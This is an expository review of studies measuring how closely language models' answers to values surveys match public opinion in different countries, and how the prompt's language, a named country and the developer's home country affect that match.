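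The coefficient for self-consistency was between 0.405 and 0.723 and highly significant. If two models were otherwise similar, the one with a self-consistency 0.1 higher would have a fit about 0.04 to 0.07 higher.

Part of this relationship is statistical, because random variation in a model's answers weakens their correlation with anything else, including a country's opinions. In the standard formula, the observed correlation is the underlying one multiplied by the square root of the measure's reliability. If a model's underlying fit with Denmark were 0.8 and its self-consistency 0.49, the observed fit would be about 0.8 × 0.7, or 0.56. A new version of the model could then seem to have moved closer to Danish opinion just because it answered more consistently. The researchers included self-consistency in the regression to guard against this mistake, and its large coefficient suggests that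 studies without this control could be misled.

They also used it to test whether the language of a question affects the answer. A model's answers agreed significantly less between languages than within one, so the differences were larger than repeating the question in the same language would produce. This is evidence that these models do not express one fixed view in every language, but it does not show whose opinions the answers move toward.

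### Closer to the United States or to the language's home

The second regression asks whether the answers in each language fit the United States better than the places where people speak that language natively. If *F* is a model's fit, the coefficient for model *m* in language *l* is

$$\beta^{\text{US}}_{m,l}=\left[F_{m,l}(\text{US})-F_{m,l}(\text{local})\right]-\left[F_{\text{random}}(\text{US})-F_{\text{random}}(\text{local})\right].$$

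The second bracket is the same difference for randomly generated answers and should be close to zero. A positive coefficient means the model is closer to the United States.

In English and in Portuguese, all nine models gave answers closer to American opinion than to local opinion. Only one did in Danish, and none did in Dutch. For English, "local" means the other English-speaking countries, such as Kenya and the United Kingdom, so that result shows only which English speakers the models resemble. The Portuguese result is more informative because the models' answers fit American opinion better than Brazilian and Portuguese opinion.

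Rystrøm and colleagues think the number of countries using a language explains the pattern. Text in Danish or Dutch comes mostly from one country and may express a fairly uniform set of values, while text in English or Portuguese mixes several. The weak gains for Spanish in the other study fit this explanation. But the two languages that did well are from wealthy countries in northwestern Europe, which could also explain the pattern, and four languages are too few to separate the two explanations. Rystrøm and colleagues propose testing Japanese, Spanish and Swahili.

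The test also has no English baseline for Denmark or the Netherlands. If a model's answers in English were already closer to Danish opinion than to American opinion, it would pass the Danish test whether or not asking in Danish had any effect.

The two studies' Portuguese results are compatible. Seven of the eight models that Liu and colleagues tested gave answers closer to Brazil's when asked in Portuguese, but those answers could still have been closer to the United States' than to Brazil's.

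### The size of the effect

In the study by Liu and colleagues, the language cue alone raised the average similarity score across all eight models and ten countries from 0.847 to 0.862. This removed about a tenth of the distance between the models' forecasts and the survey results. On a question with four ordered options, it is equivalent to moving between four and five of every hundred answers one option closer to the country's survey answers. For Vietnam, which had the largest gain, it is equivalent to moving about eight in every hundred.

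Even this small gain may not be entirely due to the country's own opinions. The tables compare the answers in each language only with the matching country or countries. If a prompt in Chinese led a model to spread its percentages more evenly, its score could rise for China and for many other countries too, because the Wasserstein measure favors evenly spread answers. Scoring the Chinese answers against Germany, and the German answers against China, would show whether the gain is specific to the matching country.

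The paper tests other changes to the prompt, such as shuffling the options or giving three examples instead of five. The countries' scores before and after these changes had correlations of 0.966 to 0.998, so the countries kept nearly the same relative positions. But all the scores could still have shifted together by 0.015, so a rewording in English might have moved them as much as a new language did.

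Changing the language of a question altered tuned models' answers more than repeating the question did. In most of the models and countries tested, it also brought the models' forecasts slightly closer to the speakers' opinions. The gain was largest for languages tied to one country, close to zero for Uruguay, and sometimes negative for GPT-5.

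## Experiments that compare the question's language with a named country

In July 2026, Wedgwood and colleagues tested both language and country cues on four recent models: Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.4, Qwen3-235B and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Changing the language altered many answers, but on average it brought them hardly any closer to those of the language's speakers. For all four models, asking for a prediction of how someone from a particular country would answer produced a closer match. The language result seems to contradict the small gains that Liu and colleagues found, and several other experiments with both cues help narrow down why.

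### One question, four prompts

Wedgwood and colleagues chose 101 questions from wave 7 of the World Values Survey. They left out questions about a country's own parties and institutions, and questions that make little sense for a model, such as how satisfied it is with its life. They paired seven languages with 13 countries: Arabic with Egypt, Jordan and Morocco; English with Great Britain, Kenya and the United States; Spanish with Argentina, Colombia and Mexico; French with Canada; Hindi with India; Russian with Russia; and Chinese with China. For each pairing, the model received the question in four forms:

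- the question alone, in the local language;
- the question with "I am from Egypt" (or another country) before it;
- the question with "Answer as if you are from Egypt" before it;
- the question with "How do you think someone from Egypt would answer?" before it.

The sentences about the country were also in the local language. A prompt that named Egypt, for example, was always in Arabic and never in English. The experiment can therefore measure the effect of adding a country's name to a prompt in its language, but not the effect of the name alone, except for the three English-speaking countries.

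Every prompt ended by telling the model to pick one of the listed options or, if unsure, the one that "best matches your view". This wording suits questions about the model's own opinion but conflicts with requests to predict someone else's.

The study measures both of its scores, the size of the shift and directional alignment, from the model's answer to the plain English question. Directional alignment cannot be larger than the shift, just as someone who walks a mile cannot end up more than a mile closer to home.

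Because the model picks a single option, its answer is scored as 100% for that option. Suppose a country splits 10%, 40%, 40%, 10% over a four-point scale. By the normalized Wasserstein distance, a model that picks the first option is 0.50 away, and one that picks the second is 0.23 away. A model that moves from the first to the second has a shift of 0.33 and a directional alignment of 0.27. No single answer can get closer than 0.23, because the respondents disagree. This is one reason the models' English answers were 0.31 to 0.37 away from the human ones, about twice the average distance for the written percentages that Liu and colleagues collected.

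### What the language and the country did

Each cell gives the size of the shift, then the directional alignment:

| Model | Language only | User's country | Assumed identity | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.137, −0.005 | 0.166, 0.007 | 0.193, 0.031 | 0.261, 0.073 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.105, −0.010 | 0.150, 0.018 | 0.192, 0.019 | 0.209, 0.019 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.128, 0.012 | 0.168, 0.038 | 0.216, 0.059 | 0.238, 0.075 |
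| Qwen3-235B | 0.128, −0.034 | 0.169, −0.007 | 0.216, 0.020 | 0.255, 0.034 |

On a four-point scale, the shifts from language alone are equivalent to moving one step on three or four questions in ten. But shifts toward and away from the speakers' answers nearly canceled out, and for Qwen the shifts away were clearly larger. *Clash of Languages* (2026) found a similar result. Where models placed the politically neutral point differed between languages, but these differences did not correlate significantly with speakers' survey answers on any of 11 topics. With 16 languages, the test could have missed a weaker link.

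The total of 21,008 answers equals 101 questions times 13 pairings, four prompts and four models, so the averages in the language column probably include the three English pairings, where the language-only prompt is the starting point itself. If all pairings count equally, leaving those three out would make each figure in the column about 30% larger without changing its sign. The total also allows only one answer per combination, so some of the shift could be variation that would appear if a researcher repeated the English question.

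The prediction prompt produced the largest shifts and, except for Claude, clearly the best alignment. Even so, most of the shift did not improve alignment. Alignment was 32% of the shift for Gemini, 28% for GPT-5.4, 13% for Qwen and 9% for Claude. Gemini's score also covers fewer answers, because it gave a usable answer to 79% of the prediction prompts, compared with 97% for GPT-5.4. Gemini refused most often in Arabic.

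Stating the user's country had a smaller effect, which fits what Pourdavood found when Claude gave advice to users who mentioned where they lived.

### Religion moved, trust in institutions did not

The topic figures are for prediction prompts, so they show what the models could do when given a country's name and language together. Religion and science improved most, with a directional alignment of 0.187 for both GPT-5.4 and Qwen and 0.175 for Gemini. Claude's clearest gain was also on this topic. Belief in God and the importance of God were among the questions that improved most. Qwen also gained 0.090 on gender and equality, while GPT-5.4 gained 0.111 and Gemini 0.130 on economic fairness and work.

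Answers to questions about trust in institutions, the fairness of elections, corruption and what is essential to democracy improved little or got worse. Qwen's alignment was −0.022 on trust and −0.014 on democracy and government. GPT-5.4's answers greatly overstated how far trust in institutions in India is above the world average, and did not show that trust in China is far above average.

Wedgwood and colleagues suggest that models do better on differences that are widely recognized than on those that require detailed knowledge of a country's institutions. The results by country fit this explanation. Jordan had the highest score for three of the four models, and Egypt, India, China, Kenya and Colombia also scored well. Great Britain, Canada and the United States scored lowest. When the prompt named one of these three countries, Qwen's answers moved away from those of its people, by 0.020,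 0.030 and 0.012 respectively. A broad picture of a religious country is useful when the model starts from a secular answer, but such a picture is much less useful when the starting answers are already close and only a few need correcting.

Models built for a particular language did not solve the problem either. The researchers tested Jais for Arabic, YandexGPT for Russian and Airavata for Hindi. With the prediction prompt, Jais's answers moved away from those of Arabic-speaking respondents (−0.022), while the answers of all four large models moved toward them (0.036 to 0.121). Airavata matched Claude on Hindi, at about 0.03, but GPT-5.4 and Gemini reached 0.093 and 0.108. The specialized models were much smaller than the general ones, so this comparison is weak evidence about the value of specialization.

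### Why a matched design can mislead

A design in which each country appears only with its own language has another weakness. The language may change how the model uses the answer scale, whatever country the question is about. Suppose a model estimates how acceptable people find loud laughter on a bus, from −2.5 to 2.5. The figures here are invented:

| Language of the prompt | Estimate for Turkey | Estimate for Germany | Difference |
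|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.2 |
| Turkish | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| German | 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.2 |

A matched design, which asks about each country in its own language, can exaggerate how well a model distinguishes countries. In this example, the model's estimate is 0.2 for Turkey when asked in Turkish and 0.9 for Germany when asked in German. The difference is 0.7, so the model seems to distinguish the two countries much better than it did in English. A crossed design, which asks about both countries in both languages, shows that the estimates still differ by only 0.2 when the language is the same. Asking in Turkish lowers both estimates, and asking in German raises them.

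Eriksson, Vartanova and Strimling used both designs in *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms* (2026). Their human data come from 25,422 people in 90 societies, who rated 150 scenarios that combined 15 behaviors with 10 situations. About 70% of the respondents in a typical society were students, so the averages are not nationally representative. The researchers asked GPT-5, GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro to estimate the average rating that people from a named society would give. Every prompt in the language comparisons named the society, so these comparisons test what the language adds when the model is already told the society.

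In English, the models made the 90 societies look too similar, with the spread of their estimates only 43% to 49% of the spread in the survey. The researchers then repeated 30 of the scenarios for 16 societies in a local language, using the survey's own translations. Claude's spread rose from 41% to 82% of the surveyed spread, which removed 69% of the shortfall. GPT-5.4's shortfall fell by 53%, GPT-5's by 23% and Gemini's by 22%.

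The estimates also became somewhat more accurate. The average correlation with the survey across societies rose by 0.04 to 0.12 but remained low, at 0.27 to 0.43. The average error fell by only 0.02 to 0.11 points on the five-point range.

For the crossed test, the researchers asked about Brazil, China, Germany and Turkey in each of the four countries' languages. The first three columns of figures below give the spread of the estimates as a share of the surveyed spread. The last two give the slope, which is how much higher the model's estimate is for each additional point in a society's real rating. A slope of 1 would mean the estimates differ as much as the real ratings do.

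| Model | Spread: all in English | Spread: all in one other language (average of four) | Spread: each in its own language | Slope: English | Slope: own language |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.47 | 0.46 | 0.46 | 0.35 | 0.28 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.75 | 0.21 | 0.36 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.41 | 0.64 | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.41 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.43 | 0.51 | 0.65 | 0.48 | 0.53 |

GPT-5.4 behaved much like the invented model. Its spread doubled when each society had its own language, but the increase disappeared entirely when all four shared one. Over half of Claude's increase remained with a shared language, so Claude did separate the societies more when the prompt was not in English. But its slope barely changed, which means the extra separation did not match the real differences between the societies any more closely.

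The slope rose for GPT-5.4 and Gemini, but neither increase was larger than its standard error. GPT-5.4 also did at least as well when the researchers asked about all four societies in German (0.39) as when they asked about each in its own language. This suggests that any real improvement did not depend on matching the language to the society.

People in Algeria and Saudi Arabia answered the same Arabic questionnaire, so Arabic alone does not indicate which of the two countries a question is about. Even when the prompt named the country, no model reproduced the difference between the two countries' answers, in English or in Arabic.

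### Advice in the user's language

People ask chatbots for advice more often than they ask them survey questions. In April 2026, the independent researcher Jeripity Venkata gave Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash ten personal dilemmas for *When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?* In one, the user's family is pressing for an arranged marriage, and in another, the user has a job offer abroad but also has aging parents. The study covers ten countries and 840 responses.

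Unlike Wedgwood and colleagues, Jeripity Venkata also tested English prompts that named the country. For India, for example, the study asked questions in Hindi, in Hindi with "I am from India", and in English with "I am from India". It used an English prompt with no country named once, for the United States. Comparing the two prompts that name India isolates the effect of language, because the country is the same in both.

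Two other models, Llama 3.3 70B and DeepSeek-V3, scored each response from 1 (strongly collectivist, favoring family and community) to 5 (strongly individualist). When the question named the country, asking it in the local language lowered Claude's average by 0.144, toward collectivist advice, and raised Gemini's by 0.139. GPT-5.4's average rose by 0.094, which was not statistically significant. Jeripity Venkata concludes that GPT-5.4 ignores the language and follows the stated country, but its change was two-thirds the size of Gemini's, so the evidence that GPT-5.4 and Gemini differ is weak. With a correction for testing three models, Gemini's result would no longer be significant and Claude's would be borderline.

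The scores may also be unreliable, since those of the two judges correlated at only 0.575 and no native speakers checked them. A judge may score Hindi advice differently from the same advice in English, which could create a false effect of language. But this bias would tend to shift all three models' scores in the same direction, so it does not easily explain why Claude's and Gemini's moved in opposite directions.

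The judges also knew which country each user came from, and might have scored the same advice differently for that reason. Nigeria happens to allow a check, because its "local language" was English and so its prompt with no country was identical to the American one. The average scores were 4.17 and 4.23, so knowing the country probably made little difference, at least in this case.

The plain English prompt scored 4.23. Averaged over the nine countries other than the United States, the score was 3.94 when the prompt was only written in the local language, 3.71 when it named the country in English, and 3.74 when it did both. Much of the apparent effect of language came from Hindi, which scored 3.15, while the other seven translated languages scored between 3.90 and 4.10. As in the survey experiments, naming the country had a larger effect than writing in its language. Once the prompt named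 the country, using the local language made almost no further difference on average.

It is harder to tell whether the advice moved closer to local opinion, because Jeripity Venkata compared it with a few World Values Survey items, several of which seem to be mislabeled. For example, the paper describes question 31 as a measure of obedience, but the question is whether men make better business executives than women. It describes question 75 as a measure of gender roles, but the question is about confidence in institutions. The comparisons between prompts do not use these items, but the study's headline finding, that the advice is more individualist than the user's own society, depends on them.

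### English and Chinese, with and without China

In *DeepSeek's WEIRD Behavior* (December 2025), Luther and Brown questioned six models in English and in Chinese. In each language, they used each of three country cues, telling the model that it was an average person, an average person from the United States, or an average person from China. The models were DeepSeek-V3 and V3.1, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, and OpenAI's GPT-4, GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5. "WEIRD" in the title stands for Western, educated, industrialized, rich and democratic.

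The questions come from a survey by the Dutch psychologist Geert Hofstede, whose 24 items produce six scores for a country, such as individualism and acceptance of unequal power. Each model completed the survey 20 times under each prompt. Dividing the published totals by six models and six scores gives the average distance from China, in points on a scale of roughly 0 to 100:

| | No country named | China named |
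|---|---|---|
| Asked in English | 37.5 | 26.3 |
| Asked in Chinese | 31.8 | 29.4 |

Naming China in an English prompt gave the closest match. Prompting in Chinese improved the match when the prompt named no country, but made it slightly worse when the prompt already named China. Rigouts Terryn and Bulté (2025), in *LLMs and Cultural Values*, found much the same with ten models, 11 languages and 63 questions from Hofstede's survey and the World Values Survey. Stating a cultural perspective improved the match more than changing the language did, and doing both was no better than stating the perspective in English. First-language speakers had corrected the translations, so poor wording probably does not explain why language had the weaker effect.

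Liu and colleagues did not check whether answers in Chinese also moved closer to countries other than China, and Luther and Brown's totals help with this problem. In Luther and Brown's results, switching from English to Chinese increased the average distance from the United States from 18.2 to 24.1 points and reduced the distance from China. A general drift toward the middle of the scale could not easily cause both changes, so the language seems to have had a more specific effect on the models' answers.

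Five of the six models' answers moved closer to China's scores when the models were asked in Chinese, but GPT-4.1 accounted for nearly three-quarters of the net shift, and GPT-4's answers moved a long way in the other direction. Both DeepSeek models' answers stayed closer to the American scores than to the Chinese ones under all six prompts. DeepSeek-V3's answers were closest to the American scores when the prompt told it, in Chinese, to be an average person from China.

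The formulas for these distances multiply differences between average answers by 25 to 40, so a model that changes one answer by a single step can move a country score by 40 points. The researchers also chose the constant in each formula to center the models' range of results. With another constant, some shifts toward China would become shifts away from it. Comparisons between prompts whose results differ by only a few points, such as the two that name China, are therefore uncertain.

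### Why the results for language conflict

Three of these studies measured the effect of language with no country in the prompt, and did so against human survey data:

| Study | What the prompt asks for | Form of the answer | Effect of the language alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | How humans may respond | Percentages for every option | Closer in 64 of 80 cases |
| Luther and Brown | The answer of an average person | One score per question, averaged over 20 surveys | Closer to China for 5 of 6 models |
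| Wedgwood and colleagues | The option closest to the model's own view | One option | Alignment from −0.034 to 0.012 |

The two studies' results conflict less than their headline findings suggest. Liu and colleagues found an average gain of 0.015 in similarity, which is equivalent to a directional alignment of 0.015. The four models that Wedgwood and colleagues tested averaged −0.009. Both averages are close to zero, and Gemini's result of 0.012 would be consistent with either study.

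The distance measure is unlikely to explain the rest. Both teams used the normalized Wasserstein distance for questions with ordered answers, which make up most of the World Values Survey. Liu and colleagues also recalculated their scores with two other measures, and the results correlated at 0.86 to 0.93 with the originals. This evidence is only indirect, because the check compared scores across countries and they did not report whether the gain from changing the language stayed the same. The English and Chinese experiment used Hofstede scores, which are a different kind of measure.

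The form of the answer could matter more. Suppose a model leans 60% toward "agree" in English and 55% in Chinese, and Chinese respondents are less inclined to agree. Percentages written by the model would show a small move toward the Chinese respondents, but its single answer would be "agree" both times. If the model went from 51% to 49%, its single answer would change from "agree" to "disagree". Single answers therefore miss many small shifts and exaggerate a few, which makes a small average gain hard to detect. None of these teams asked the same models for both kinds of answer in several languages. The two studies that used Hofstede's questions asked for single choices and still found some improvement from language, so the format does not prevent one.

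The most likely explanation is that the studies set different tasks. Liu and colleagues and Luther and Brown asked about people in general, and a prompt in Chinese is a good clue that those people are Chinese. Wedgwood and colleagues asked for the model's own view, and a model can predict what most Chinese people think without giving that opinion as its own. Their experiment supports this explanation, but only for prompts that name a country. GPT-5.4's alignment rose from 0.007 when the user mentioned a country to 0.073 when the prompt asked for a prediction. A direct test would ask, in Chinese and without naming China, how people would answer, but their experiment had no such prompt.

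Both studies that found gains tested GPT-4, GPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3, though not necessarily the same versions, so their results can partly show whether the choice of models explains their disagreement. GPT-5 behaved similarly in both studies. Asking in Chinese helped a little, naming China helped much more, and doing both helped most. But when asked in Chinese, GPT-4 moved toward China in one study and away from it in the other. When the prompt already named China, asking in Chinese helped DeepSeek-V3 in one study and hurt it in the other. Unless the versions differ greatly, differences between models cannot explain these reversals, so the questions, the prompts or the scoring must explain part of the disagreement.

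Liu and colleagues took their translations from the official questionnaires, Jeripity Venkata used Google Translate, and Durmus and colleagues had the model itself translate the questions. A bad translation could easily hide a small gain or create one, but none of these studies tested this by giving the same model an official and a new translation of the same question.

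## Country rankings: whose opinions the default answers resemble

When the prompt is in English and names no country, most current models give answers closest to those of people in the United States, other English-speaking countries or northern Europe, and furthest from those of people in countries such as Egypt, Libya and Myanmar. The 2023 GlobalOpinionQA experiment produced a similar ranking from a single model, and later studies have found similar rankings for models made in China. The ranking is harder to interpret, because a country can come near the top just because its people's answers are close to the world average.

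### DeepSeek-R1 and 66 countries

Liu and colleagues first asked eight models the questions in English and compared their answers with those from all 66 countries and regions in their wave 7 data. They give the most detail on DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model. Its similarity scores were highest for countries such as the United States (0.8972) and Chile (0.8948), and lowest for countries such as Egypt (0.7855) and Myanmar (0.7881). On a question with four ordered options, about 31 of every 100 of the model's answers would have to move by one option to match the Americans' percentages, and about 64 to match the Egyptians'.

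The model's answers were not especially close to opinions in China, with a score of 0.8174. GPT-4, an American model, scored 0.8152 for China, and the two models' country rankings were similar overall. All eight models scored high for the United States, Canada, Chile, Thailand, Mongolia and Slovakia, and low for Bangladesh, Myanmar, Libya and Egypt.

Liu and colleagues suggest that models' answers resemble opinions in countries like the United States and Chile because the internet contains so much English and Spanish text. That does not explain the resemblance to Mongolia or Slovakia, which they speculate the model learned about indirectly, through regional media. At least part of the pattern has a simpler explanation.

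### Why an average answer resembles many countries

Suppose people in three countries answer a yes-or-no question, and the shares who agree are 50%, 80% and 20%, so the world average is 50%. A model's figure is 60%. With two options, the similarity score is one minus the difference between the two percentages being compared.

| Country | Share who agree | Model's score (60% agree) | World average's score (50% agree) | Difference |
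|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 0.90 | 1.00 | −0.10 |
| B | 80% | 0.80 | 0.70 | +0.10 |
| C | 20% | 0.60 | 0.70 | −0.10 |

The model's answer is closest to country A's, but only because A's answer is in the middle. Compared with the world average, the model's answer leans toward country B's. A ranking by raw similarity would put A first and wouldn't show this lean.

Liu and colleagues average the human answer distributions across countries, score that average against each country as if it were another model, and compare its scores with those of the model being tested. They call a model over-aligned with a country if it scores higher than the average does, and under-aligned if it scores lower. DeepSeek-R1 was under-aligned with most countries, over-aligned with some rich ones, and almost exactly level with the average for the United States. It was under-aligned with Chile, Slovakia and Mongolia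 despite its high raw scores for them, because the world average matches those countries even better.

The paper plots the average's scores but does not print them. It does list the countries for which each of five models came within 0.02 of the average, and it prints the models' scores for ten countries. Together these are enough to work out approximate ranges:

| Country | DeepSeek-R1 | GPT-5 | World average (inferred) |
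|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 0.897 | not printed | 0.88 to 0.92 |
| Chile | 0.895 | 0.905 | at least 0.925 |
| Germany | 0.854 | 0.883 | 0.83 to 0.86 |
| Japan | 0.854 | 0.874 | 0.86 to 0.87 |
| South Korea | 0.861 | 0.866 | about 0.88 |
| China | 0.817 | 0.835 | at least 0.855 |

DeepSeek-R1 has nearly the same raw score for Chile as for the United States, but the world average matches Chile's answers better than the model does. The models' low scores for China are more surprising, because the world average matches China's answers clearly better than either model does, even though those answers are unlike most other countries'.

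The paper does not list GPT-5 among the models that came within 0.02 of the average for the United States. It is not listed for Germany either, because it exceeded the average there by more than 0.02. The same is probably true for the United States, although the printed figures are not enough to confirm this. GPT-5's absence therefore does not necessarily mean that it has moved away from American opinion.

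The finding that DeepSeek-R1 is closest to the United States is weaker evidence of a lean than it seems, because the average of all the countries is about as close to the United States. Still, every model makes errors, and errors unrelated to nationality would leave it further than the average from nearly every country. A model that is further than the average from most countries, but about as close to the United States and closer to some other rich countries, does lean toward those countries.

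The prompt asked for a forecast, so the world average would also be a good answer. These scores therefore mainly show whose opinions the model's predictions about people in general resemble.

### The American norms that models imagine

Eriksson and colleagues tested this more directly in their study of everyday norms. They had their four models rate all 150 scenarios without naming a society, and compared these ratings with those each model had given for 90 named societies. The ratings from GPT-5, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro were closest to each model's own estimate for the United States, with an average distance of 0.11 to 0.20 points on a five-point range. Those from Claude Opus 4.6 were closest to its estimate for Australia, with the United States a very close second.

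Closeness to the average cannot explain this result. The mean of each model's 90 estimates was further from its default ratings, at 0.19 to 0.30 points. The models' estimates for the United States were not typical either, ranking between 40th and 81st out of 90 for closeness to their other estimates.

The default ratings matched Americans' survey answers more loosely. When the researchers ranked the 90 societies' survey results by distance from each model's default, the United States came between 4th and 24th. A model may therefore use Americans as its default and still estimate their opinions inaccurately. The survey ranking is the less certain of the two, because most respondents were students and the models tended to rate behavior as less acceptable than people did. If the default ratings were also too strict, stricter societies would have moved up the list.

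### The cultural map, from GPT-3 to 2026

*Cultural Bias and Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models* (Tao, Viberg and colleagues, 2023), an older paper, contains the best-known ranking. It placed five OpenAI models on the Inglehart-Welzel map, which political scientists use to summarize the World Values Survey. (The *PNAS Nexus* version came out in 2024 and includes GPT-4o.) The map plots each country or model as a point, reducing its answers to ten questions, on subjects such as God, abortion, national pride and trust in other people, to two numbers. One number runs from survival values, which put economic and physical security first, to self-expression values, which include tolerance and well-being. The other runs from traditional to secular values.

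The researchers told each model that it was "an average human being" answering a survey. GPT-4o was closest to Finland (0.20 units) and Andorra (0.21), followed by the Netherlands. It was furthest from Jordan (4.10), Libya (4.00) and Ghana (3.95). GPT-3.5 Turbo was closest to Sweden, and GPT-4 was closest to Australia, Iceland and New Zealand.

On this map, too, the model's default answers could be close to a country's even if the model was poor at imitating people from that country. When GPT-4o was prompted to answer as someone born and living in Finland, its distance from Finland rose from 0.20 to 2.43.

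Nguyen and Ahmad (2026), in *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment*, repeated the exercise in English with 12 models from American, French, Chinese and Arabic-focused developers. They could place ten of the models on the map, all in the self-expression half. The other two refused too many questions to be placed. Llama 3.1 8B refused to rate homosexuality or abortion, and AceGPT, a model aimed at Arabic speakers, refused to answer about national pride.

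That is a weaker finding than closeness to Finland, since half the map is a large area. The repeat study is also less current than its date suggests, because nine of its 12 models are small, with at most 8 billion parameters, and only Claude Sonnet 4.6 is recent. Claude was about one unit from the center of the map, compared with 3.3 for GPT-4o. A single model's exact position is not good evidence that newer models are moving toward the center, because making the prompt friendlier or more combative moved one model by 2.4 units.

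The nearest country is Finland on the map but the United States or Chile by the percentages, and the form of the answer probably explains much of the difference. For the map, a model gives one number per question, which the researchers compare with a country's mean. Under a fixed prompt, GPT-4o always rated the justifiability of homosexuality 10 out of 10. A whole population never does that, so a few such answers push a model toward the most liberal countries. Written percentages, as described above, tend to be less extreme.

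### Does the developer's country matter?

If companies passed their own countries' opinions on to their models, Chinese and French models should give answers that resemble those of their home countries. In *The American Ghost in the Machine*, Luther and Brown (2025) asked eight models the 24 Hofstede questions from their other study, in English and 50 times each, and compared the results with those of six countries. Each distance below is the sum of the differences on Hofstede's six scores.

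| Model | Developer's country | Closest of the six | Furthest of the six |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | China | United States (52) | China (258) |
| DeepSeek-V3 | China | United States (98) | China (314) |
| Mistral Large | France | Japan (179) | France (224) |
| GPT-5 | United States | United States (87) | Japan (255) |
| GPT-4.1 | United States | United States (108) | Japan (245) |
| Claude Opus 4 | United States | United States (114) | France (219) |
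| GPT-4 | United States | Iran (89) | United States (195) |
| Llama 3.1 405B | United States | Iran (68) | United States (181) |

The default answers of all three models from outside the United States, and of two of the five American models, were furthest from public opinion in their developer's own country.

Llama and GPT-4's closeness to Iran does not show that they have Iranian values. Their total distances from the six countries were by far the smallest, at about 700 points, compared with 1,011 to 1,234 for the other models. Scores near the middle of the scale would produce this pattern, as with country A in the invented example. The comparison also covers only six countries, so a model whose true nearest neighbor was Canada or Finland would probably appear closest to the United States. As in the same team's other study, the choice of constants in Hofstede's formulas could also change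 which country ranks first.

*Made-in China, Thinking in America* (Haslett, Huang and colleagues, 2025) reports a larger test of ten Chinese and ten American models. The models were asked whether each of 19 actions in the World Values Survey, such as divorce or the death penalty, is justifiable, and were given a 36-item questionnaire on moral values such as care, loyalty and purity. The researchers correlated each model's ratings with those of individual people, so the score depends on which items a model rates high or low, not on how high its ratings are overall. They compared the models' English answers with Americans' answers, and their Chinese answers with Chinese people's.

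On both questionnaires, the models answered more like Americans than like Chinese people. On the World Values Survey items, the average correlation with Americans' answers was about 0.32 higher than with Chinese people's for the American models, and about 0.29 higher for the Chinese models. The gap was thus only about a tenth smaller for the Chinese models, even though the Chinese government requires the country's models to embody socialist values.

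A few subjects accounted for part of the gap. The models and the American respondents were more accepting of homosexuality and casual sex than the Chinese respondents were, and less accepting of corporal punishment and of claiming government benefits without being entitled to them. Homosexuality had the largest effect, but leaving it out reduced the gap by only about a tenth. The Chinese models rated homosexuality slightly more justifiable than the American models did.

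A comparison of only two countries can show that a model's answers are closer to Americans' answers than to Chinese people's, but not that they are close to Americans' answers. Liu and colleagues found that China's answers had low similarity to those of most other countries, so a model with Brazilian opinions might also seem American when compared only with the United States and China.

Some studies do find that the developer's country matters, though unevenly. According to *Understanding Cultural Alignment in Multilingual LLMs via Natural Debate Statements* (2026), statements by Qwen, from the Chinese company Alibaba, fit Chinese values on all of Hofstede's dimensions, while DeepSeek's were closer to those of American models on several. *Do Large Language Models Encode Institutional Experience?* (2026) compared DeepSeek with Claude, GPT-4o, Gemini and Grok on moral scenarios. DeepSeek's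 ratings differed most from theirs when the scenario was in Mandarin and involved institutions, such as in corruption cases. The difference was modest and the analysis exploratory, but the study attributes the difference to political content moderation. If that explanation is right, a developer's country may matter most on subjects its government cares about, and questions on divorce or everyday manners would not reveal this effect.

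### English text and American raters

The Chinese models also bear on the two other usual explanations, that the lean comes from English training text or from American raters.

The Chinese models answered more like Americans than like Chinese people even when Haslett and colleagues compared their answers in Chinese, so the language of the prompt is not enough to explain the resemblance. The training text is still a plausible cause, because about half of the text on the web is in English, and a company that wants as much text as possible will use a lot of it wherever the company is based. Haslett and colleagues add that some Chinese models may have learned from the output of American ones, as OpenAI has alleged of DeepSeek. Either cause would make Chinese models answer more like Americans even if no Americans worked on them.

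Nguyen and Ahmad are more skeptical that training text explains where models fall on the map. They point out that three Qwen models trained heavily on Chinese all fall on the self-expression side, and that AceGPT's extra training in Arabic did not bring it near Arab countries. Neither case is a strong test, because the Qwen models may also have been trained on plenty of English, and AceGPT received its Arabic text after its original training. AceGPT also refused a question needed to place it on the map, so Nguyen and Ahmad filled in the missing answer with the midpoint of the scale, a step they do not endorse.

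Chinese companies are unlikely to have relied mainly on American raters, so American raters cannot fully explain the results. But developers in both countries train models to be helpful and harmless. Haslett and colleagues note that avoiding harm is close to "care" on the moral questionnaire, which both the models and the Americans rated much higher than the Chinese respondents did. This shared training goal could therefore produce American-looking answers regardless of who the raters were. None of these rankings can separate the effects of training text from those of tuning, because each compares finished products that differ in both. Separating them requires comparing the same model before and after tuning.

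### What a national average hides

On the cultural map, a country where half the people choose 1 on abortion and half choose 10 has the same mean as one where half choose 5 and half choose 6. Answer distributions preserve the split, but they don't show who is on which side.

Disagreement within a country can be as large as the gap between two countries. On the moral questionnaire, the Chinese participants' average ratings were slightly closer to individual Americans' ratings than to individual Chinese people's ratings. Haslett and colleagues checked whether this explained their result and found that all 20 models leaned toward Americans by much more than the Chinese average did.

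A model's answers may also lean toward a type of person more than a country. *Implicit bias in digital health*, a study of attitudes to public health, found that models represented internet users and people with more education and income more accurately than others. Such people make up a larger share of the population in rich countries, so a model that had learned mainly from them would look American or northern European in a national ranking. One way to check would be to compare the model's answers separately with those of graduates in Cairo and those of Americans who left school early. When Liu and colleagues grouped people by religion instead of country, DeepSeek-R1 was under-aligned with most groups, and only its alignment with Jews matched the average.

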